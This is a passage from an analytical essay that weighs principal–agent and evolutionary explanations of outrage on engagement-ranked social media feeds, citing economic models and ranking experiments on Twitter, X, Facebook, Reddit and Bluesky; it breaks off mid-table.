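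Machine learning can use selection without a person judging each version. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied population-based training, in which several programs learn the same task side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of programs from the best 20 percent and then slightly varies all the programs' settings, such as how fast they learn. This is literally selection, because the procedure includes variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

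The researchers worried that a recommender scored on predicting clicks could improve either by getting better at predicting what users want or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. They wanted to know whether selection would favor programs that changed users, even though the score was the same as in ordinary training.

They began with a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating gains the program half a point in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but loses it a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore scores −0.5 a round, while always cooperating scores 0. The researchers trained the programs to consider only the current round, so they should have learned to defect. With ordinary training, they almost always did, but with population-based training and a large population, they often learned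 to cooperate.

A program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high score when the method picks programs to copy. Selection therefore favored an effect on the future that each program's own training did not take into account.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Each time it put a type of article at the top of the page, the user became more interested in that type. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. The researchers trained groups of 20 recommenders with copying every 10 steps, repeated this 20 times, and compared the results with recommenders trained without copying.

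Copying the best recommenders made predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Greater accuracy alone might explain these larger changes, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those from population-based training changed users more when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could benefit from changing users.

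The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the informative result is that selection made the change larger while the stated goal stayed the same. The experiment didn't involve real users, and it doesn't show that any platform has trained its recommender this way.

The researchers also tried moving programs between different copies of the environment, so that a program wouldn't be there to benefit from the changes it had caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple game but didn't work well for the news recommender. Ordinary A/B tests don't use this remedy, because each group of users stays with one ranking rule for the whole test. A rule that slowly made its users more predictable could therefore benefit from that change. Longer tests are better at catching notifications that annoy people over a year, but they may also favor such a rule by giving it more time.

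Six years later, the question is still largely open. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes recommenders as selecting which ideas and habits spread, while people select among algorithms. Its subjects for future research include how platforms' incentives influence the evolution of machine behavior.

### Companies

The economist Armen Alchian made the classic argument for selection among companies in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers face too much uncertainty to know which course will be the most profitable, but competition still removes the companies that lose money and keeps those whose conduct happens to be profitable. He imagined thousands of travelers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so the only travelers still moving later will be those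 who happened to pick it.

Applied to platforms, the argument implies that executives' motives don't determine which companies survive. Suppose one founder ranks posts by engagement because he believes it brings people together, and another does so out of greed. If ranking by engagement is profitable, both companies survive. A third founder, who prefers a calm feed and can't sell enough advertising, goes out of business. An observer would then find only engagement-maximizing platforms and might wrongly conclude that everyone who founds a platform is greedy.

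But a company passes Alchian's test for survival by making any profit, even if it could make more. A platform that barely covers its costs may need every extra minute of use it can get, but a company as rich as Meta could lose some engagement and still be in business ten years later. The threat of extinction therefore doesn't explain why Meta holds on to that engagement.

Luck also plays a bigger role than in Alchian's example, which had thousands of travelers, because there are only a handful of large social media platforms. Suppose there are six, of which three maximize engagement. Each of those three has a 60 percent chance of surviving the decade, and each of the others has a 40 percent chance. The maximizers will outnumber the others among the survivors only 54 percent of the time. With 600 platforms split the same way, they almost certainly would.

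Heredity is weaker still, because companies seldom have offspring. They do copy one another's practices, as TikTok's rivals did when they adopted its way of choosing videos. But when Instagram gave up its chronological feed, an existing company changed its conduct, and such a change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The same is true of Facebook in 2018 and of Twitter and YouTube when they changed how they ranked posts and videos. Much of the move toward engagement ranking took place inside companies that survived it, so that part can't have come from some companies replacing others.

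A looser definition of selection fits these cases better. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) explains that Price thought selection could act on inanimate collections and didn't depend on reproduction. His equation needs only two populations, a value of the trait for each member, and a link from each later member to an earlier one. We could treat the hours people spend on social media as the population. If users move an hour a day from Facebook to TikTok, TikTok's ranking rule governs a larger share of those hours, even if neither company has changed anything. TikTok's growth is selection in this sense. But calling it selection only describes the shift in users' time and doesn't show that the ranking rule caused it.

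Selection among companies might restrain selection among the posts on their platforms. Lewontin describes a mutant form of a mold in which abnormal particles multiply faster than normal ones inside a cell, but a cell containing only abnormal particles dies. Selection among whole organisms therefore works against the mutant, even though its particles spread within cells. The same could be true of outraged posts if they spread within a platform but drive away its users and advertisers.

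Suppose two platforms carry the same number of posts, and 40 percent of posts on the first and 10 percent on the second express outrage, for an average of 25 percent. Over a year, the share expressing outrage rises by 5 percentage points on each. To keep the overall average at 25 percent, the first platform's share of all posts would have to fall from a half to a third. Users would have to leave the first platform very quickly to offset even a modest rise in outrage, and lock-in makes that less likely.

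So fitness is mostly a metaphor when applied to companies. Alchian's argument explains why a platform that can't pay its bills disappears, but it gives little reason to think a large, profitable platform must rank posts in a particular way.

### The platform as breeder

A post can leave copies only if the platform shows it to people and some of them pass it on:

fitness = exposure × response

Exposure is the number of people who see the post, and response is the average number of copies each viewer makes. Suppose 3 percent of people who see an outraged post pass it on, compared with 2 percent for a calm one. As before, 20 percent of posts are outraged at the start, and each copy is outraged or calm like its original.

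| How the platform grants exposure | Views of an outraged post | Views of a calm post | Copies of each | Outraged share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 3 and 2 | 27% |
| In proportion to response | 150 | 100 | 4.5 and 2 | 36% |
| Twice as much to outraged posts | 200 | 100 | 6 and 2 | 43% |
| Half as much to outraged posts | 50 | 100 | 1.5 and 2 | 16% |

If outraged posts get the same exposure as other posts, their share rises only because users pass them on 1.5 times as often. If the platform shows posts in proportion to how often people pass them on, this advantage is squared, from 1.5 to 2.25. Giving outraged posts twice the exposure produces the threefold advantage of the original example. With half the exposure, outraged posts become rarer even though users still prefer to pass them on.

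The platform therefore has the role of a breeder. For decades, farmers bred dairy cows for milk yield, and many herds became less fertile, which no farmer wanted, because low fertility tended to go with high yield. Likewise, a platform can optimize for engagement to earn advertising revenue and get outrage as well, because outrage goes with engagement. The two accounts are compatible here because the principal–agent account explains why the platform grants exposure as it does, and the evolutionary account explains how the population of posts then changes, including in ways that no one at the company wanted.

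"The platform chose it" and "it evolved" can therefore both be true. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that many cases of "natural" selection depend on choices, whether or not humans make them. The distinction matters more for responsibility, because a breeder can be asked to breed for something else.

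The accounts compete when they imply different causes for an advantage. If outraged posts spread just as well with equal exposure, the platform's objective isn't the cause, and changing the objective will help only if the platform is willing to hold those posts back. If they lose most of their advantage, the objective was the main cause. In the third row of the table, removing the extra exposure would lower the outraged share from 43 to 27 percent, still above the initial 20 percent, so both accounts would be partly right.

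Exposure and response are harder to separate in real data, because exposure affects response. A recommender chooses who sees a post as well as how many people see it. If Facebook shows the liberal version of the health care message to liberals and the Obamacare version to conservatives, more people will pass on each version than if it had picked users at random. Some of the sharing that looks like users' own preference for outrage may therefore result from the platform finding the users who have that preference. A chronological feed doesn't give posts equal exposure either, because it favors people who post often or have many followers.

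The two accounts also differ on whether a platform is free to select posts for anything other than engagement. Selection among companies is weak, and Facebook survived after it cut the weight of reshares in its ranking. Both suggest that a large platform has that freedom.

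## How creators adapt to what the ranking rewards

Unlike farm animals under selective breeding, creators try to work out what the ranking rewards and change their posts to match. Supporters of the principal–agent account see this as an example of it because the platform sets the rule that creators respond to, while supporters of the evolutionary account point to the resulting mix of posts, which nobody planned.

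### Quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for the same users. Each creator makes one post and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, g, which covers any cheap trick that raises engagement but annoys users, such as a misleading thumbnail or an offensive phrase. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

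cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is less than 1

value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait and α is the value to her of a post made without effort. Clickbait raises engagement as much as quality does but takes less effort. The user refuses any post worth less than zero to her. The platform shows her the post with the highest engagement among those she would accept, and that post's creator gains 1.

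Suppose there are two creators, adding clickbait takes no effort, and all users have t = 1 and α = 1. Users will accept 1 unit of clickbait in a post with no quality. To beat such a post, a creator has to add more clickbait, and enough quality that users still accept it. So quality and clickbait rise together. Neither creator can settle on one mix, because the other could beat it by adding slightly more of both. In equilibrium they choose their mix at random, with quality anywhere from 0 to 1 and clickbait always one unit higher.

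Their formulas give these averages for the post that the user sees:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement gets as much quality out of creators as ranking by quality does, but the clickbait it also encourages cancels all of that quality's value to users. Users would be better off with posts picked at random, because creators would then have no reason to invest in quality or clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any group of identical users who get some value even from posts made without either investment (a positive α). When users differ, engagement ranking sometimes serves them better than random choice.

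When γ, the effort that clickbait requires, rises from 0 to 0.5, the average quality of the post shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators now spend much of their effort on clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, which saves creators the effort of working out how to game them. That would count in favor of X's decision to publish its weights. But users gain nothing from the extra quality in this example, since a post is worth 0 to them when clickbait takes no effort and 0.08 when γ is 0.5.

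The researchers looked for the link between quality and clickbait in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top ten tweets in their personalized and chronological feeds. They treated an angry tone as clickbait and the number of likes as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the personalized feeds and 0.09 in the chronological feeds. This is weak support for the model because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes without any extra quality.

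### How engagement ranking can cost the platform engagement

Engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking when users are all alike, but it can produce less when some users tolerate clickbait much better than others.

Suppose half of users have a tolerance of 0.1 and half have 0.7, with everything else as before. The amount of clickbait that attracts the tolerant users drives away the others, so each creator aims at one half or the other. Creators put less effort into posts for a smaller audience, and the average quality of a post is 0.19, compared with 0.5 under quality ranking. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant users, and the others find nothing they will accept. Ranking by engagement produces an average engagement of 0.56 per user, about 16 percent less than the 0.67 that quality ranking would have produced.

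An A/B test could easily miss this. On any fixed set of posts, engagement ranking gets the most engagement because it selects posts for engagement. If a platform tries quality ranking on 1 percent of its users, creators will keep making posts for the other 99 percent, and the test will show a loss in engagement. Only a switch large enough to change what creators make could show a gain. A platform that relies on ordinary tests could therefore keep a ranking rule that doesn't serve its users or its own interests.

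This is hard to explain on the principal–agent account, which predicts that the platform gains where users lose. The evolutionary account explains it better, since a rule that performs best in every test on today's posts will survive even if a different rule would lead to better posts. But the platform chose to rely on those tests, and it could run a trial on a whole country to give creators there a reason to adapt.

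The result is a limited guide to real platforms. Platforms can't observe quality directly, although Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate from occasional user feedback might be good enough. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that users can tell what a post is worth before they open it, which clickbait is designed to prevent. If users often find out only afterward, their refusals to open posts do less to limit clickbait, and engagement ranking harms the platform less.

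### Paying creators in attention

A platform can also use its ranking to get more work out of creators. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that rewards creators with views. The quality of a post is the creator's ability multiplied by her effort, and she makes the effort only if she expects enough views in return. Users give their feed attention only while it is worth it to them. Better posts therefore let the platform fit more advertisements into the feed, but it can't sell the views it gives to creators.

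In this model, the most profitable policy hides the least able creators, shows the middling ones only to people interested in their subject, and shows the most able to everyone. If a talented football creator gets views from people who dislike football, he works harder, his fans get better videos, and the platform can show those fans more advertisements. The people who dislike football get a worse feed. A video can therefore go viral because the platform is rewarding its creator with views, even though many viewers don't like it.

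A platform can also pay creators in money instead of views. Suppose an advertisement earns the platform 0.5 cents per view, and a creator values a view at 0.2 cents. The platform earns more by showing the advertisement and paying him 0.2 cents. If he values the view at 0.8 cents, giving him the view costs the platform less than paying him. Chen and colleagues find that payments remove irrelevant posts from the feed only when attention is worth more to the platform than to creators.

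Of these models, this one comes closest to making creators the platform's agents. Responsibility is also clearer here than in the clickbait model. The platform sees quality perfectly and knows what each user likes, so it shows people irrelevant posts because that is profitable, not because it has misjudged their interests.

### When nobody looks for quality

Quality can also disappear without any ranking by engagement. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model creators and users who adapt to each other. In each round, m creators make one post each. Only good posts take effort, but all posts earn their creators the same amount per view. Each user has time for a fraction σ of the posts. A good post is worth b_H to a user and a poor one b_L. Selective users give up value c_A to find the good posts,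 while the rest view whatever posts they come across. Creators tend to copy creators who are doing better, and users tend to copy users who are doing better.

Being selective pays best when the share of good posts equals σ, so that a selective user can just fill her time with good ones. If there are fewer, she runs out. If there are more, people who don't search find plenty anyway. At that best point she gains mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) compared with someone who takes posts at random. Quality is therefore certain to collapse if:

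mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A

Suppose there are 20 posts, each user has time for 10, and a good post is worth 1 point more to a user than a poor one. When half of the posts are good, a selective user sees 10 good posts and an unselective one sees 5 on average, so being selective gains her 5 points. If the effort of searching takes away 10 points, users stop being selective. Good posts then get no more views than poor ones, and creators stop working to make good posts.

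In another example, a good post is worth 3 more than a poor one, and searching reduces a user's benefit by 2. The gain from being selective can now reach 15, and users and creators settle into a balance. By the researchers' formulas, about 93 percent of posts are good, although fewer than 4 percent of users are selective. A few selective users can sustain quality for the rest if creators value views enough relative to the effort of making good posts. If quality falls, searching becomes more worthwhile, which rewards effort and raises quality again.

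The collapse condition doesn't depend on what creators earn per view. Doubling the payment for every view wouldn't prevent a collapse, because poor posts would earn twice as much too. Even where quality can survive, a feed that starts with almost no good posts and almost no selective users will stay bad.

This is a nearly pure case of the evolutionary account. Users in the model who don't search see posts at random, so no platform is steering them, and the collapse is in no one's interest. On a real service, however, the platform largely determines c_A, the effort it takes to find good posts. Good search tools and labels reduce that effort, and Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that a flood of AI-generated posts would increase it. Their model hasn't been fitted to data, and it treats all creators as alike. It also assumes that users get some value from even a poor post, which leaves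 out the posts they regret seeing.

### What people get out of posting

In all these models, creators want views or the money that views bring. Acerbi thinks this leaves out too much. People also post for the sake of their reputation, their side or their friends, so a post can spread even if its readers aren't very interested in it.

He cites a comparison of what people read and what they shared on the BBC's website. People most often read about accidents and disasters, but most often shared stories about social welfare and about science and technology. Across categories, reading and sharing were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. People who share a science story may mainly want others to see that they read science stories.

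The social psychologist William Brady and his colleagues focus more on what holds the audience's attention. Brady writes in The Conversation that people are strongly inclined to learn from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional, which he abbreviates to PRIME. This inclination was useful in our evolutionary past because copying successful people saves effort and noticing rule-breakers helps a group cooperate. Recommenders designed for engagement amplify PRIME information as a side effect, and creators exploit this. Prestige is then easy to fake, and users come to think that political groups are further apart than they are. Brady uses the term "functional misalignment" for the mismatch between social learning, which helps people cooperate, and recommenders, which are built for engagement.

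*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that Brady and colleagues studied Twitter debates on contentious subjects and found that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent. If the effect compounds, three such words would raise them by 73 percent.

Acerbi and Brady can both explain that number. Someone who retweets is reacting to a tweet and also publishing it to her own followers. She may pass it on because it made her angry, or because her friends would approve of her anger. Comparing what people read with what they share can distinguish these motives, which retweet counts alone cannot do. The BBC figures fit Acerbi's explanation better.

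What spreads also varies between communities. Acerbi describes a study of archaeologists on X, among whom good news and professional achievements spread better than hostile posts. The archaeologists used the same platform as people arguing about politics and presumably shared their psychology, but they had different reputations to protect. Brady's 20 percent figure comes from contentious debates, where showing loyalty to a side matters most.

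Acerbi's other main evidence is less convincing. In the studies that report it, the features researchers have used to predict engagement typically explain only 10 to 20 percent of the variation between posts. He infers from this that people succeed with many different strategies. But luck would also leave most of the variation unexplained, as it seems to have done with most of the copied Facebook texts.

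The two positions are closer than they look. Brady's fuller model includes people's wish to reinforce their group identity, and Acerbi accepts that a post has to appeal to readers to spread. They differ more on what changing the ranking would do. A different ranking rule should make the feed much less angry if recommenders mostly amplify what readers can't ignore. But if people post angrily to impress their allies, they will keep doing so as long as their allies can see it.

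### How likes train people to post

People may also adapt without any plan. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how soon people post again, using more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They adapted a theory of how rats learn to press a lever for food. In their version, posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes, so people who have been getting more likes should wait less.

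For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, a model with this kind of learning described the timing of posts better than a model with a fixed pace. When a user's recent rewards were high, the gaps between their posts were about 18 percent (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18 percent shorter on the forums.

Some other factor might have led people both to post more and to receive more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 176 participants 25 minutes to post memes as often as they wanted. Each post received a random number of likes, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. Participants took 10.9 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. The quality of their memes can't explain this difference, because it had no effect on the number of likes.

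Lindström and colleagues measured when people post, not what they post, but timing alone can change a feed. When the gaps between posts are 18 percent shorter, people post 22 percent more in the same period. If creators whose style earns more likes also post that much more often than others, their style will become more common even if no one changes what they make. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared each person's busier and quieter periods, not different people.

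Likes influence some users less than others. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, found that a model combining reward learning and habit fitted the posting of 2,696 Twitter users better than Lindström's model did. People who posted often were more habitual, so the most frequent posters may be among the slowest to react when the platform changes what it rewards.

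### Agents, strategists or carriers

A creator who receives a share of YouTube's advertising revenue is the best candidate for an agent of the platform. She has a contract, and the company pays her for videos that keep people watching between advertisements. Even so, she usually decides what to make, and she can post the same video elsewhere. Acerbi expects paid creators who need a mass audience to follow the platform's measures closely, and those who live on subscriptions to follow their subscribers' preferences instead.

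Most people who post have no such arrangement. The baker posts photographs of her loaves to sell bread. If the platform shows the photographs to more people, she may post more, but that doesn't make her its agent.

Creators can anticipate what the ranking will reward. A creator who reads X's published weights can change her next post immediately, whereas a carrier of selected content changes only after one kind of post has outdone another. The clickbait model depends on this foresight, because its creators work out what will win before anyone has seen a post. Creators can still look like carriers when they paste a chain message into a status or repost a photograph unchanged, and habitual posters also fit that description, at least in part.

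Creators are therefore best described in general as independent strategists, though paid creators act as agents, and people who repost or post out of habit act as carriers. On this description, the platform is responsible for what it rewards but not for every post that results. X didn't write the question about which city has the worst drivers, but its 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, and anyone who wanted an audience could see that starting an argument would help.

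## What experiments show about each account

Creators respond to what a platform rewards, so a new ranking rule should eventually change what people see. The processes that the two accounts describe can operate at once. But if we treat each account as the whole explanation, they lead to different predictions about how much the content would change, how quickly, and what the platform would lose by improving it.

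| What changes | Principal–agent account alone | Evolutionary account alone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform stops ranking by engagement | Harm falls sharply, and the platform loses engagement | Harm continues, because users go on sharing the same kinds of post |
| The platform ranks by something else | The feed follows the new objective, at some cost in revenue | Posts that score well on the new measure multiply, including kinds nobody wanted |
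| The company no longer earns money from attention | It chooses a different objective, and harm falls | Harm continues wherever posts still compete for attention |
| Time passes after the change | Most of the effect comes at once | The effect builds up over many rounds of posting and copying |

Short experiments can miss effects that appear only as creators adapt. Suppose outraged posts make up 40 percent of a ranked feed, and switching to chronological order cuts that to 35 percent. If the share stays there, users and creators were the main cause. If it falls to 15 percent over a year, as creators find that outrage no longer wins them a larger audience, then the platform's objective caused the harm through selection, and an experiment lasting a few weeks would miss most of the effect.

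A separate test is whether a platform would lose anything by reducing a harm. If it wouldn't, a conflict of interest with its users doesn't explain why it hasn't done so.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with those users would have seen without it. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. They then showed users both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about each tweet's politics and emotions, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

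The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. Among tweets of all kinds, the largest difference was 0.47, in how angry the author seemed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked timeline would seem angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the timelines didn't differ.

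| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
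| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the service longer. The company therefore gained users' time from a selection of political tweets that they said they liked less. The principal–agent account predicts this conflict, although the audit can't show whether Twitter knew about it. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked timeline, so the conflict doesn't seem to extend to the whole feed.

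Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked timeline. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the ranking rules that bring users back. If testing shaped the ranking, it seems to have favored strong feelings of any kind over good moods.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. From the 20 or so tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten the user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This timeline was happier than the ranked one and less angry, partisan and hostile. But nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline.

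A recommender that followed users' stated preferences might therefore still show Democrats many attacks on Republicans. Users asked for this part of the divisive content, so a platform's disloyalty to them can't explain it. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced the hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side. It also didn't give users tweets they rated lower, because the tie-break only chose between tweets that a user had rated equally. The researchers chose from only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. Twitter could have chosen from far more, so the results might differ on the real service.

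The audit can detect the immediate effect of ranking, but it can barely detect slow selection among posts. If years of engagement ranking had led people to write angrier tweets, both timelines would contain more of them, and comparing the timelines would not reveal the increase. Twitter's ranking had also influenced whom people followed, which helped shape the chronological timeline.

### Switching the ranking off and on

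In the best-known attempt to remove engagement ranking, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change lowered engagement and substantially altered how much political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar null results from experiments on Meta's platforms that limited reshares, removed political advertisements or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

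These results seem to show that the ranking rule doesn't cause polarization, at least over a few months. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranking off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In 2023 they recruited X users in the United States. About three-quarters used the ranked "For you" feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

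| Effect in standard deviations | From chronological to ranked | From ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

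Switching the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. This is probably because people began following accounts that the ranked feed had shown them, and those accounts would keep appearing after a return to chronological order. By the end, 11.7 percent of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers estimated that the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranking contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts.

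The company's ranking started the change, as we would expect under the principal–agent account. The evolutionary account also gains support, because the effects persisted without the ranking through each user's list of followed accounts, which carried over much as inherited traits do. The null results of 2020 are therefore weaker evidence of Meta's innocence than they first seem, because Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed also kept the friends and pages they had gathered under the old one.

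The asymmetry may also have arisen because people who had chosen X's chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control.

The experiment also doesn't show whether X's owner wanted a conservative tilt. Posts in the ranked feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the tilt could be a by-product of ranking for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

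### Changing what the ranking rewards

Switching a ranking off removes all its effects at once, whereas *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a single change. A browser extension reordered X's "For You" feed before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four, about a tenth of the average feed.

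The researchers ran two ten-day experiments side by side during the 2024 US election campaign, with 1,256 participants in total. The first three days of each served as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the other, it added more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than people whose feeds were unchanged, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Flagged posts also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but these effects did not last until the final survey.

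So changing the ranking can alter people's feelings within a week. But engagement ranking may not favor hostility itself. In this study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones. A ranking that promoted political posts for their engagement would therefore promote the hostile ones too. Outrage would then be a by-product, like the dairy cows' low fertility.

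The study's results on engagement differ between versions. The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. ScienceBlog and The Decoder report that in the version published in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. If people do spend less time on X when their feeds are less hostile, the company has a financial reason to leave the hostility in, although apparently not a large one.

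Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension applied one of five new rankings to some participants' feeds and left the others unchanged. Two rankings moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news stories from 95 credible sources.

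Taken together, the new rankings reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, this would reverse about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The effect looks large by that comparison mainly because polarization has risen slowly, by about 0.6 degrees a year.

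With the new rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The claim that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement therefore holds only for X. The small trade-off on Facebook and Reddit is what the principal–agent account predicts. On X, the new rankings reduced polarization and increased time spent, so the company's interest in engagement can't explain why it hadn't adopted something like them. It may never have tried them. A company that keeps whatever beats its current rule in small A/B tests can miss a better rule that differs from it in many ways. The researchers say they don't know why X differed.

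Participants also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers suggest this may be because they hadn't tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because more news about the other party is depressing. Either way, an agent loyal only to its user might reject these rankings, so polarization here looks more like an externality than an agency cost.

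### Engagement ranking that earned nobody any money

Facebook, Reddit and X all sell advertising, and there is little evidence from other services. However, William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, another was chronological, and a third gave less weight to politically extreme users.

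The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports that, compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and by nearly 80 percent after it. The researchers had set the objective themselves and had no advertising to sell, so engagement ranking can increase the outrage in a feed even if nobody profits from it.

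This result weakens the claim that the profit motive causes outrage directly, but profit may still explain why companies choose engagement ranking. Testing that would require observing what a company chooses when it doesn't earn money from attention. The Bluesky experiment doesn't do this, because the researchers chose the engagement feed to imitate companies that earn money from attention. It also provides little evidence about whether posts would adapt to a different business model.

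If the ranking rule stayed the same throughout, the increase from 37 to nearly 80 percent must have come from changes in what people posted or how they reacted to it. The same objective can evidently produce quite different feeds when people post different things.

Kellogg Insight reports that the engagement feed also led people to overestimate how much others in their network disliked the other party and to underestimate how acceptable toxic language was. According to Northwestern University (2026), the feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people who had the feed with fewer extreme voices enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. On this evidence, engagement ranking made users worse off without increasing engagement. A large company with more data could probably predict engagement better than the researchers did, so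 Facebook or X may still gain from engagement ranking.

### A simulated network with half its feed ranked by popularity

Field experiments rarely change the feeds of everyone on a network, but simulations can. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 users with personas based on a US election survey. A language model was used to choose what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed. Each of the five runs lasted 10,000 steps.

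Three familiar problems appeared. Users mostly followed people from their own party, and only about 8 percent of the links between partisans crossed party lines. A tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization," but their basic setup doesn't support this. Five of the ten posts in each timeline were widely reposted and came from accounts the user didn't follow. Picking posts because many people have reposted them is a form of engagement ranking.

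Their chronological condition is a cleaner test, because it selected those five posts by time instead. Inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, fell considerably. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one user or post has nearly everything.

| | Half the feed ranked by reposts | Chronological |
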